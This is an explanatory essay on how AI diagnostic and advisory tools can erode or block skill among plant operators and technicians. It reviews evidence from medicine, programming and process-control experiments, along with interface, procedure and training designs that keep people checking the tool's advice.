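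Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice after a tool takes over the work. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from "upskilling inhibition", in which people never acquire a skill because the tool does the tasks they would have learned from. Deskilling is a risk for experts, such as a technician who could read a vibration spectrum five years ago but has since relied on the tool's diagnoses, while upskilling inhibition is a risk for novices, such as a trainee who has never had to diagnose a pump alone.

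A plant can detect an expert's decline by comparing their current results with their earlier ones. A trainee has no earlier results, so the plant would need to compare the trainee with others who learned without the tool.

One person can face both risks. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that someone can have a well-formed skill in one domain while still forming one in another. An experienced pump operator whose plant buys its first gas compressor might get worse at diagnosing pumps and never get good at diagnosing compressors if they rely on AI advice for both.

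### The operator kept for the hard cases

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described both risks in process plants. She observed that designers who think operators unreliable automate whatever they can, and leave operators the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. Operators then mostly watch the automatic system and take over when it can't cope. Those rare cases are the hardest, and automation has removed the routine work that would have kept the operators in practice for them.

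When controlling a process manually, an experienced operator moves it to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Timing fades without use, so an operator who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced again. If the process starts to swing after they take over, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged their own correction. Taking over also requires more skill than usual because something is already wrong.

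Diagnostic knowledge also becomes harder to recall when operators seldom use it. Bainbridge argues that knowledge of how a process behaves develops only when operators use it and see the results, so those who learn it only in a classroom will understand and remember little. The automated plants of the time still had operators who had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants depended on skills that later generations could not be expected to have. To diagnose a fault, operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but operators have no such time before an emergency.

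Bainbridge also considered computers that only advise. Operators who follow advice react more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves, and get "no practice in being 'intelligent'". For example, a technician who reads "bearing fault" and orders a bearing without investigating further gets no practice in diagnosis.

"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) recommends that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, where that is impractical, practice on a simulator. Because unknown faults can't be simulated, it recommends that training for extreme situations teach general strategies rather than specific responses. It adds that the most successful automatic systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators intervene least often.

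*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument that draws on other people's studies, and it doesn't measure how much skill operators lose. It also applies less fully to advisory tools than to automatic controllers, because an advisory tool leaves the decision to a person. A technician who checks each diagnosis against the spectrum is still practising, so skill loss should depend on how often people check.

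### Doctors who go back to working without AI

Most writing on deskilling in medicine consists of concerns about it. Natali and colleagues searched three databases, followed up citations, and kept 22 papers on AI and deskilling. Six reported interviews about people's attitudes, and the other 16 were reviews, essays and opinion pieces. Natali and colleagues identified 17 concerns in these papers, such as weaker clinical judgement, but interviews and essays can't show whether doctors have got worse.

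The best measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel through a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of skill loss, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) at four Polish centres. That study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

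The comparison wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or season could explain some of the fall. Doctors with a new AI tool might also save it for the patients most likely to have adenomas, which would lower the rate among the others without any loss of skill. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years, so the doctors may instead have become used to searching less carefully, which would be easier to reverse.

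*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The inexperienced doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the experienced ones more than 1,000. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

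| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using the AI was statistically significant. It didn't last, although Pedersen and colleagues had expected it to. The final rate of 36.3% looks like a partial gain only because the doctors with the highest initial rates did most of the last examinations. If every doctor had kept their original rate, the group would have reached 35.8%.

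The trial is weaker evidence against deskilling among the experienced doctors than its conclusion implies. The confidence interval for their odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, and the lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The trial also doesn't rule out blocked learning among the inexperienced doctors, who were no better at working unaided in their last phase than in their first, on average 17 months earlier. They may have stopped improving for other reasons, but the trial had no comparison group of trainees who never used AI.

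Searching a bowel for polyps is more like inspecting products for defects than diagnosing why a pump vibrates. These doctors also performed every examination themselves, so the AI took away less of their practice than a tool that delivers a finished diagnosis would.

### Learning with an assistant that has the answer

The clearest evidence that AI can block learning comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library they had never used. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, code reading and debugging.

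The assisted group averaged 50% on the quiz and the unassisted group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers ran the trial. The assisted group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors, which are the closest to fault diagnosis. PPC Land reports that developers without the assistant ran into three times as many errors while working, including some specific to Trio that the quiz later covered. Resolving these themselves probably taught them to recognise such errors.

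Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the assisted developers into six patterns of use. Those who delegated everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Those who repeatedly used the assistant for debugging took 31 minutes and scored lowest, at 24%. Those who let the assistant write the code and then worked to understand it scored highest, at 86%. These figures are only suggestive, because the 26 people averaged about four per pattern and chose their own pattern. Developers who learn easily may also be more likely to ask for explanations.

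InfoQ (2026) describes the participants as mostly junior engineers, but 29 of the 52 had at least seven years of coding experience. They were beginners only with this library, as an experienced pump technician would be with a new type of compressor. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible, which probably encouraged delegation. Production pressure could do the same in a plant. The trial doesn't show how much either group would remember a month later.

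The results of other trials depend on what the AI does for the learner. Fan reviews a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Compared with students who had no AI, those given a chatbot that answered freely scored 48% higher on practice problems but 17% lower on a later exam without AI. Students given a version that offered hints instead of solutions scored 127% higher on practice problems, and the researchers detected no drop in their exam scores. In a trial with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant improved later unaided test scores, and most of the gain lasted a week. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while people who had the assistant write text lost theirs once they had to work without it.

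Fan concludes that learning probably depends on how much of the thinking the person does, but notes that no trial has randomised this directly. Researchers can assign someone a tool that gives hints, but can't make them think about the hints. More effort isn't always better. In Alsaiari and colleagues' trial of 329 students, those who received only prompts to reflect often failed to act on them. A trainee asked "What else could cause this vibration?" may not know enough to answer.

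### What is known from industry

These medical, programming and classroom studies did not include plant operators, and the industrial evidence at hand consists more of concerns than of measurements. Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025), in *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, held workshops and interviews on quality control over two years with manufacturers and technology providers, in a project that included the car, aerospace and coatings industries. They warn that workers could become too dependent on automation and gradually lose the ability to question decisions and diagnose problems. They list principles for preventing this, such as recording what experienced staff know, but they did not test whether inspectors had lost any skill.

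The evidence here is indirect and comes from older research on training. Bainbridge cites work showing that simple pictures of a control panel are enough to teach people to recognise faults that show in steady readings. Faults that show only as changes over time require a simulator with changing readings, and learning to recognise known faults does not prepare people for unknown ones. A tool that labels each fault for a trainee provides, at best, this limited training in recognition.

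Ordinary plant records may show that technicians with the tool close jobs faster, but not whether those technicians could have diagnosed the faults alone. Fan describes the same gap in data on how people use AI assistants, which covers tasks and results but not what users can do unaided. A plant could measure unaided skill by having technicians diagnose old recordings without the tool before it arrives and every year afterwards.

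### How reliance and skill affect each other

Some of the papers that Natali and colleagues reviewed treat over-reliance as the cause of deskilling, while others treat it as a result. Both can be true at once. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, built a mathematical model of this loop. It describes a person who does many similar tasks, handing some to an AI and doing the rest alone. Let s be the person's skill and m the AI's, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and let p be the share of tasks that the person delegates. The model has two equations:

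rate of change of s = s(1 − s) · [(1 − p)(1 − s) − d·p·s]

rate of change of p = c·p(1 − p) · [(1 − s)² − (1 − m)²]

The factors s(1 − s) and p(1 − p) keep s and p between 0 and 1. In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − s) is what the person learns from the tasks they do alone, and they learn more when they have more left to learn. The term d·p·s is what they forget by delegating, at a rate set by d. In the second equation, (1 − s)² measures how badly the person performs and (1 − m)² how badly the AI does. The person delegates more when the AI does better than they do and less when it does worse, at a speed set by c.

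The feedback creates two stable outcomes. Depending on where they start, people either reach full skill and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and lose the skill.

Suppose two technicians each have a skill of 0.4 and use an AI with a skill of 0.5. With the paper's default settings (d = 2 and c = 3), a technician who starts by delegating 20% of tasks to the AI improves until their skill passes the AI's, then delegates less and less. One who starts at 30% also improves at first, to a skill of about 0.44. But their delegation grows faster than their skill, and they eventually practise too little to make up for what they forget. Their skill never reaches the AI's and declines towards zero. A manager who looked only at the early months would see both technicians improving.

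If a person always delegates the same share p of tasks, the loop disappears and skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + d·p), whatever its starting level. With d = 2, that is about 0.67 for someone who delegates 20% of tasks and 0.54 for someone who delegates 30%. In the model, a plant could therefore prevent the collapse by fixing the share of faults that technicians diagnose alone.

In the model, better AI makes the collapse more likely. A person as skilled as the AI ends up in the low-skill state if they delegate more than (1 − m)/(1 − m + d·m) of their tasks. That threshold is a third when m is 0.5 and about 8% when m is 0.85. (These are positions on the model's scale, so 0.85 doesn't mean the AI is right 85% of the time.) The model also predicts that beginners fall into the low-skill state at lower levels of delegation than skilled people, and that overestimating the AI makes falling into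 it more likely. A better AI can also appear to help for longer before the person falls behind where they would have been without it.

Huang and Vishnoi present their model as a description of possible patterns and have not fitted it to data from real people. Two of its assumptions fit industrial plants poorly. It assumes people get accurate feedback on every task, which lets them learn from their mistakes and compare themselves with the AI, but technicians often never learn the root cause. The main version also assumes that people learn nothing from delegating a task, but a technician who checks a diagnosis does learn something. When the researchers let people also learn from the AI's output, the low-skill state remained, though people kept some skill.

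The model also averages the AI's performance over all tasks, so a person who has lost all skill still performs as well as the AI does on average. This leaves out the harm that worried Bainbridge most, when someone out of practice has to take over a rare case that the automatic system cannot handle.

### The case that tools spread expertise

Apprenticeship is slow and needs experts to teach it. Writing for instrumentation.co.za, the process engineer Gavin Halse recalls that young engineers typically trained for three years, often alongside operators who knew their plants intimately. He writes that many of those operators have now retired and that plants run with fewer and less experienced people. *Operational Drift Is Risky Business for Power Generators* (Kolli, 2026) describes a major workforce transition among power-plant operators. Both sources are trade-press articles, not counts of workers.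 But if they are right, some plants without an advisory tool would realistically have to rely on trainees who have no expert to ask.

There is good evidence that AI can quickly improve novices' performance. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which call-centre workers resolved 15% more issues with an AI assistant, and report that the least experienced or least skilled people tended to gain most in call centres, consulting, legal work and writing. The inexperienced doctors in Norway found more polyps while the AI was on. But AI business advice helped Kenyan small-business owners who were already doing well and hurt those who weren't, and the least experienced IT staff in Allen and Choudhury's experiment did worse with their tool.

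These studies measure work done with the tool, which can improve without the person learning anything. The evidence that novices keep an advantage afterwards is weaker. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI detection did better in their later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. But they studied only six doctors and used existing records, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The mathematics students whose chatbot gave hints did far better during practice but no better than the others on the exam.

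A defender of the tools can argue that unaided skill matters little if the tool is always available. That depends partly on how accurate the tool is. With a tool that is right 85% of the time, the expert in the earlier table, who corrects 60% of its wrong advice, is right in 91.45% of cases. If years of reliance cut that 60% to 10%, the expert's accuracy falls to 83.95%, a loss of 7.5 percentage points. With a tool that is right 98% of the time, the same decline in skill lowers accuracy by only one point.

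A better tool makes lost skill matter less on average, but the harm also depends on which faults the tool misses. If the 2% it misses include the dangerous ones, the plant has lost the skill where it needed it. The argument that better tools make up for lost skill is most convincing for common faults with modest consequences, such as worn bearings on a pump with a spare.

### Directing the AI and learning to judge it

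Rousse and Scapini think expertise is changing rather than disappearing. They argue that experts increasingly direct AI systems, judge the results and take responsibility for them, even when they could not have done the work themselves. They call this orchestration expertise and describe three stages, which they relate to the Dreyfus model of skill. In the awakening stage, people realise that their old skill is no longer enough. In calibration, they learn through practice what the AI does well and badly. In reimagination, they ask whether the job should keep its present form.

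Their main example is Maya, a restaurant chain's accountant with fifteen years' experience. Her employer gave her three months to build a live revenue report in software she had never used. Pasting in ChatGPT's code failed repeatedly. She made progress when she began asking which steps to take instead of for the finished work, and checked the results against her own spreadsheets and the company's accounts. She noticed, for instance, when the AI returned figures for a whole year instead of the days she had requested. Other professionals in an online group also helped her, including a financial controller who showed her how to structure her data.

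Maya's case comes from a consulting project that one of the authors led, so it illustrates their argument more than it tests it. Maya had also learned accounting before she had AI and had reliable records to check its work against, advantages that a trainee in a plant may lack. A technician can sometimes check a diagnosis similarly, by measuring the pump's alignment or its vibration after a repair. An operator in an alarm flood usually has no such record to consult, and one who could not make the diagnosis alone would have little basis for judging the AI's.

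Rousse and Scapini recognise that the new kind of expert they describe may have no successors. They cite research finding that junior hiring has slowed in knowledge work exposed to AI, though economists still debate the reasons. If newcomers never do the basic work, they may not develop the judgement needed to direct an AI. Rousse and Scapini call this the vanishing bottom rung.

One proposal is AI-calibrated apprenticeship. Novices would still do some of the basic work themselves, then work through many more cases with the AI than a traditional apprentice would see. They would compare its output with known examples, and a human mentor would explain why an answer was good or bad. Employers would protect jobs for novices, give them limited tasks with real consequences, review their work routinely and keep a shared library of the AI's failures.

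A trainee might practise this way on old vibration recordings with known root causes, writing down a diagnosis for each before seeing the tool's. For the misaligned pump, the mentor would show them the peak at twice the rotation speed and the log entry about the new motor. This would give the trainee the practice and feedback that Bainbridge thought essential, and keep them from copying a wrong diagnosis without learning that it was wrong.

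Rousse and Scapini report no trial of the scheme. The mathematics students who received hints did about as well as the others on the exam, which gives the scheme some indirect support, but a chatbot's hints are not the same as a mentor's guidance. Many plants are also about to run short of mentors. If a plant wants its veterans to teach this way, it has to free them from some of their regular work before they retire, or pay some of them to come back.

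## Interfaces, procedures and training that keep operators checking

A diagnostic tool can leave technicians with little to do except supply readings. Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, watched technicians use an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The system asked for measurements, which the technicians took and typed in, until it had enough to display a diagnosis. Some technicians did only this, while others kept forming their own view of the fault and stepped in when the system's requests stopped making sense.

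The active technicians did better because the work seldom went as the system's designers had planned. Instructions left out steps, people made mistakes they had to undo, and some equipment was in a condition the system did not cover. Getting past these obstacles took knowledge that technicians who only passed on readings were not using. The study is unusually relevant because the work was close to plant maintenance. But the active technicians may also have known more to begin with, in which case their role explains only part of the difference.

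A technician at the misaligned pump who only gathers data enters the vibration level and the bearing temperature. If the system never prompts for recent maintenance, the diagnosis will not account for the new motor.

### Judging the person and the tool together

David Woods, then at the engineering company Westinghouse, had made the general argument two years earlier in *Cognitive Technologies*. He objected to judging a tool by how often its own answers are right. A plant needs the person and the tool to reach the right answer together, and the pair can do worse than the tool alone, as happened with the distrustful expert in the earlier table.

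Woods describes a typical design in which the person collects data for the machine and filters out its bad answers. Filtering is hard because the person has had little part in the reasoning and must accept or reject the result whole, while remaining responsible for the outcome. Woods expects people in this position either to find reasons to reject every answer or to accept them all, because the consequences for them of wrongly overriding the machine would be too serious.

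Studies of human advisers suggest a better arrangement. Woods cites research by Alty and Coombs on a university's computer help service. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for particular facts, thought, and gave an answer with little explanation. The answer usually solved some problem, but often not the one causing the user's difficulty, just as replacing a worn bearing doesn't straighten the shaft that wore it. In the better sessions, the adviser and the user shared control and worked out together what the problem was.

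Woods supports this argument with examples but reports no experiment on the alternative. Several later design features fit the argument, since they all give the operator something to do besides accept or reject the advice.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

The simplest such feature hides the tool's diagnosis until the operator has recorded one, so that the message can't anchor the operator's first idea.

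In the best-known early AI experiment on this, Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways to keep people from accepting AI advice too quickly: making them answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, making them wait for it, or letting them choose whether to see it. According to Ashktorab and colleagues, these measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that worked best. A plant that introduces such a measure should expect complaints, and operators who must answer first may type "unknown" to get to the AI's answer.

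In Ashktorab and colleagues' own experiment with customer-support dialogues, prompts to think first improved the overall quality of the work but did not significantly reduce the damage when the model had made something up. Participants who had to write their own answer first on some tasks also used more of the AI's text on tasks without that requirement. The researchers suggest that participants were saving effort after working harder earlier. Similarly, an operator who must record a diagnosis for every pump might check the AI's advice less on compressors, where the plant has no such rule.

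Woods raises a different objection, that an operator who works out an answer and then compares it with the machine's is duplicating the machine's work. Duplication catches occasional slips, but a plant gains more when the operator contributes something the tool lacks. A novice's first diagnosis adds little that the tool lacks, though making it is good practice. An expert's adds more, but the expert may also find it harder to give up. The heart-trace experts in Campagner and colleagues' analysis answered before seeing the advice, and they often rejected it when it was right.

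No experiment described here gave novices and experts the same advice both with and without asking them to answer first, so the prediction from Klein's work that experts should benefit more from it remains untested. A plant could reduce the risk that operators cling to their first answer by asking them for two possible causes and the reading that would distinguish them. An operator who has written "bearing or coupling, check the spectrum" has less reason to defend a single cause than one who has written "bearing".

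### A tool that criticises the operator's diagnosis

A critic responds to the operator's proposed diagnosis or plan with problems it has detected, whereas an adviser makes the proposal itself. Researchers had built medical critics by 1983, including one that Langlotz and Shortliffe adapted from a program that gave its own recommendations. Woods lists responses that would help, such as a warning that a plan's preconditions are not met, a reminder of relevant information or a note about side effects. If a technician proposes fitting a new bearing, a critic might show "No high-frequency vibration recorded" or "Motor replaced ten days ago".

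Whether people put up with criticism probably depends on how often it is justified. The earlier expert is right 90% of the time and uses a tool that is right 85% of the time. When the two disagree and one of them is right, it is the tool 39% of the time (8.5% of all cases, against 13.5% for the expert). For a novice who is right half the time, the tool is right in 85% of such disagreements.

If an AI tool flags an expert's diagnosis as doubtful without giving a reason, the expert will find that most of these warnings are mistaken and will soon ignore them. If the tool points to a particular log entry, the expert can judge that entry in a few seconds, even if the tool is unreliable. A novice has more reason to heed the warning but may not understand what the entry implies.

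A critic also gives no warning when it makes the same mistake as the operator. If the veteran wrongly diagnoses a bearing fault and the critic uses the classifier that has already made the same diagnosis, the veteran may take the lack of a warning as confirmation. Reminders avoid this problem if they don't depend on the classifier. For example, a rule that displays any maintenance from the past month is useful without a diagnosis.

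### Leaving more of the decision to the person

A tool's degree of automation rises as it takes over more of the work, from gathering and analysing data to choosing an action and carrying it out. A lower degree should keep people involved, and some evidence from aviation supports this. In a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues describe, pilots dealt with ice on the wings or the tailplane. One aid showed them where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. With either aid, pilots did better than with no aid when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Errors by the aid hurt performance more when it recommended a response, and pilots followed the recommendation even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

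Manzey and colleagues compared three degrees of automation among the 42 aided students in their first life-support experiment.

| What the tool did | Average time to identify a fault | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 28.3 s | 6 of 14 |
| Also listed the actions to take | 28.5 s | 7 of 14 |
| Also carried them out once the student confirmed | 20.9 s | 5 of 14 |

The differences in the last column are not statistically significant, but with 14 students per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Still, all three tools supplied a finished diagnosis, so students with the simplest tool could be misled by a wrong diagnosis just as those with the most automated tool could, and removing the list of actions doesn't help much with that kind of error.

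A higher degree of automation did have a drawback later, when everyone worked without a tool for the last 40 minutes. The students who had been carrying out the actions themselves kept the oxygen level in range better than they had at the start, while those whose tool had acted for them did slightly worse after only two hours of using it.

To change the diagnosis users make, a tool has to stop recommending one. In 2025, de Vries, Franke and Schrills tested this in *Can Less Be More?* with 11 doctors and 10 medical students, who diagnosed forearm fractures in children and chose treatments. One version of the tool recommended a diagnosis and treatment and gave its reasons. The other commented on whatever diagnosis the user proposed and let them compare several. Hospital doctors had scripted everything both versions displayed, and in 3 of the 12 cases they based the advice on a wrong measurement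 of how far the bone had shifted.

The effect of switching versions did not differ significantly between doctors and students on any measure. On the cases with wrong advice, the students scored 0.70 higher with the recommending version, and the doctors scored 0.27 higher with the commenting one. The ten students' scores varied so much that the standard error of their difference is also about 0.70, so it could easily have arisen by chance. The results are therefore weak evidence for De Vries and colleagues' reading that novices over-rely on the less automated tool.

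According to a note beneath the results table, positive figures favour the commenting version, which would reverse the finding. The note is probably wrong, because the figures are the recommending version's scores minus the commenting version's, and the discussion is consistent with that.

The paper's explanation is still plausible. A tool that comments on hypotheses helps only people who have good ones, and a trainee who has never heard of shaft misalignment won't propose it. De Vries and colleagues cite a study of airport baggage screening in which experts seemed to use an aid to confirm their own ideas, while novices used it as a guide. Lower automation may therefore suit people who are already competent, but the evidence is weak.

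### Displays that show how the process works

Ecological interface design, which Jens Rasmussen developed with the engineer Kim Vicente, helps operators diagnose faults themselves instead of giving them a diagnosis. Ordinary screens show each measurement separately, so operators must remember how the measurements should relate. An ecological display draws these relations, so a fault shows up as a shape that looks wrong. The designers wanted operators to spot ordinary problems by eye, as in skill-based and rule-based behaviour, and still have what they need to reason about unforeseen ones.

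The relations come from physics. For a vessel of liquid, for example:

rate at which the contents rise = flow in − flow out

A display could draw the flows into and out of a vessel as two bars joined by a line, which is level when the flows match and tilts when they don't. At Milford Haven, a tilted line would have shown the operators that more was entering the vessel than leaving it, whatever the valve indicator showed, provided the flow meters worked.

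For the pump, a display could show the motor, coupling and pump in a row, with the vibration at each bearing housing beside its normal value. The technician could then do the topographic search described earlier without having to take the measurements first, and could check "bearing fault, 85%" against them without opening another screen.

Most of the extra work falls to the plant's engineers, who have to work out the relations for each process and install enough sensors to display them. A drifting sensor can distort the display, and operators have to learn new screens. Most tests have used simulated processes without a diagnostic tool, so they don't show whether such displays help people reject wrong advice. The design probably suits people like the recent graduate, who knows the physics but not the machine, and experienced operators who meet an unfamiliar fault. The veteran may gain less,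 since someone who has never learned why a misaligned shaft shakes the machine on both sides of the coupling could still conclude from the display that two bearings are bad.

### Ranking past cases and possible faults

Some tools search a plant's records for past faults that resemble the current one and list them with the solutions that worked. If the tool prominently displays other operators' ratings of these solutions, people could copy the top case without studying the fault.

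The Fraunhofer study *Case-based decision support for fault diagnosis* (2019) used two experiments with a simulated system for the processing industry to compare case ratings shown as graphics with ratings given in words. The highest-rated case usually, but not always, contained the right solution. The researchers expected graphics to make people faster and more careless. People opened the top-rated case first when the ratings were graphical, but they analysed the situation just as well and were just as accurate, even in the second experiment, which made relying on the ratings as attractive as possible.

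Given this result, designers can put the most promising case at the top of the list. But the result doesn't rule out over-trust in case lists, because a null result depends on how many people took part and how hard the wrong cases were to spot. The ratings themselves can also be wrong. A crew that replaced a healthy bearing just as a temporary vibration stopped would rate the repair highly, and their case would move up the list for the next technician. Ratings are more useful when they record what the crew found inside the machine rather than whether the crew was satisfied.

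Tools can also rank possible faults by probability. *Evaluating Technicians' Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance* (2024) compared this with a fault tree, the traditional method of working through causes in a logical order. Thirty college students repaired a model of a machine tool's sensor circuit. Students using the fault tree took 477 seconds on average, and those using the ranked list took 563.

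The researchers had assigned the probabilities at random, and a student who followed either system exactly needed eight checks. The extra 86 seconds therefore came from reading and using the list, and don't show whether accurate ranking helps. Checking one component took between 45 and 86 seconds on average, so a ranking accurate enough to save two checks would recover the time. Five students using the list replaced seven sound parts in total, and three students using the tree replaced three, but the difference was not statistically significant.

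### Procedures and advice on the same screen

Operators already have written procedures and may use them instead of an AI tool. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) describe one group of participants who ran the simulated formaldehyde plant mentioned earlier with both an AI support system and on-screen procedures. Many used the procedures instead of the AI. Some tried to follow both, thought that the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI.

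Smaller design faults also mattered. Several participants didn't notice the AI's suggestions at first, and some skipped crucial steps while following them. Participants often forgot to press the button that acknowledged a suggestion, although designers add such buttons to make people pause. One person trying to close a window pressed the emergency shutdown because both buttons were blue. The group without prioritised alarms took longer to respond and opened more screens than necessary.

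These are observations, not measured comparisons, and the participants had one hour of training. Working operators would know the procedures much better, which would probably strengthen their preference for them. A simple remedy is to put each check in the procedure operators already follow. If the work order for a bearing has a line for the highest vibration peak, the technician has to look at the spectrum to fill it in, whether or not they have used the tool.

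### Letting people see the tool fail

Plants usually tell operators that a diagnostic tool can be wrong. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested whether it helps to let people experience this in training. In their experiment, 24 people practised on the simulated life-support system with its diagnostic tool. All of them were told that the tool could fail, but some also encountered wrong diagnoses during practice. That group later checked the tool's diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, but did not monitor the system any more closely when the tool reported nothing.

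About a fifth of the participants, or about five people, still followed a wrong diagnosis later. That is too few to show whether the training had reduced such mistakes.

A second experiment reversed the training. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had one group of engineering students practise with a tool that failed to flag two of ten faults, while another group was only told that it might fail. In the test, the tool failed to flag two faults and misdiagnosed the last one.

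| | Warned only | Warned and saw missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the tool was silent | 14.43 | 19.06 |
| Missed the first unflagged fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Missed the second unflagged fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |

Seeing missed faults made students watch the system, but it didn't make them check diagnoses more thoroughly. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, and 74% of all the students followed the wrong diagnosis. Training helped only with the kind of failure the students had met, so a plant that wants to prevent both omission and commission errors has to include both missed faults and wrong diagnoses in training.

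The first unflagged fault caught out four in five students in the warned-only group, and the second caught out only about one in five. A single real failure taught them nearly as much as the training had, but in a plant that failure might be dangerous. With only about ten students in each group, the exact percentages mean little, though the difference between groups on the first fault is statistically significant.

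The effect may last for a while. In the 88-student experiment described earlier (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, *Misuse of automation*), none of 22 students who had seen the tool fail at the start followed a wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and two of 22 did after twenty. That difference is too small to show that the protection fades. None of these experiments had people use the tool for longer than an afternoon, so they can't show how often a plant should repeat the training.

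*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The Berlin results mostly fit this if "prevent" means eliminate it entirely. They also show that practice with failures substantially reduces some errors, while a warning alone leaves many people unprepared.

This training requires simulator time and an instructor who can make the tool fail on demand. If half the diagnoses in a session are wrong, trainees may learn to distrust a tool that is right 85% of the time, so the instructor should tell them the real figure. All the participants in Berlin were inexperienced, and it is unclear whether veterans would gain as much. De Vries and colleagues cite a study of personnel selection in which knowing that an AI could be wrong made both experts and novices review its advice more deeply, and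 novices gained most from detailed instructions.

Training for the rest of the job also matters. Idaszak and Hulin (1989) connect passive monitoring with training that teaches operators to match each signal with a response. They argue that operators trained this way find it hard to move from routine scanning to diagnosing a failure. An AI tool that names a fault gives these operators another signal to match with a response.

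### The pump with the features combined

Suppose the plant combines these features. When the vibration rises, the technician's screen shows the drawing of the motor, coupling and pump, with each reading beside its normal value, but no diagnosis. The technician writes down two possible causes and the evidence that would separate them. The AI's diagnosis, "bearing fault, 85%", appears only after that, together with any maintenance from the past month and three similar cases, each with what the crew found when they opened the machine. The technician can't submit a work order for a bearing without first entering the highest peak in the spectrum.

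The veteran writes "bearing or loose mounting". The classifier also identifies the bearing, so a critic that used only the classifier would show nothing. But the maintenance entry about the new motor appears, and the veteran, who has seen machines shake after a motor change, decides to measure the alignment.

After looking at the drawing, the graduate writes "coupling or bearing" and names the evidence that would settle the question. When the tool then shows a bearing fault, the graduate finds that evidence in the spectrum. Without the note, it would be easier to assume that the tool had taken something extra into account.

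The confident technician gives the same diagnosis, loose mounting, twice in different words. When the tool gives a different diagnosis, the technician is right to dismiss it but does so for a bad reason. The drawing and the log entry may help, but nothing in the workflow forces anyone to change their mind. A supervisor who asks for the measurement before approving the job might make the technician do so.

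All this might take 20 minutes. By the earlier condition, if a wrong diagnosis wastes eight hours and the tool is right 85% of the time, the checks save time overall when they correct more than about 28% of the tool's mistakes. If they also lead the technician to reject one in twenty of its right diagnoses, that threshold rises to about 56%. A novice who corrects half the mistakes would then lose slightly more time than the checks saved, although the practice might justify the loss. No one has tested the combination, and the features could interfere with one another, for example if a long list of reminders hid the one about the motor.

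### Where time pressure breaks it

The technician at the pump has days to make a diagnosis, but an operator in an alarm flood has far less time. In Ung's simulated floods, a new alarm arrived about every 33 seconds, so about two more would arrive while an operator spent a minute writing down a diagnosis. At Milford Haven, about 25 would have arrived in that minute.

Having operators decide before they see the AI's advice would probably fail earliest, because it delays any help. A critic needs the operator to type something in, and past cases take time to read. Operators would also find it hard to follow a sequence of steps. In one of Amazu and colleagues' scenarios, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, and none did while other alarms were sounding.

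Some participants in that experiment turned to the AI only when they saw they had no time to work through the procedures. That is reasonable, but it means people may rely on a tool most when they are least able to check it. A plant's record of careful checking on quiet days is therefore weak evidence of what its operators will do in an emergency.

Process displays and training are the features most likely to keep helping operators check during an alarm flood, because the displays need no typing and the training has already happened. The plant's engineers can do some of the remaining checking in advance by deciding, for each diagnosis the tool can give, which actions would do little harm if the diagnosis were wrong, such as cutting the feed by a tenth. Operators could take those actions without checking the diagnosis and use their few spare seconds to check before taking actions they can't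 undo.

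## Advice that shows uncertainty, abstains or adapts to the user

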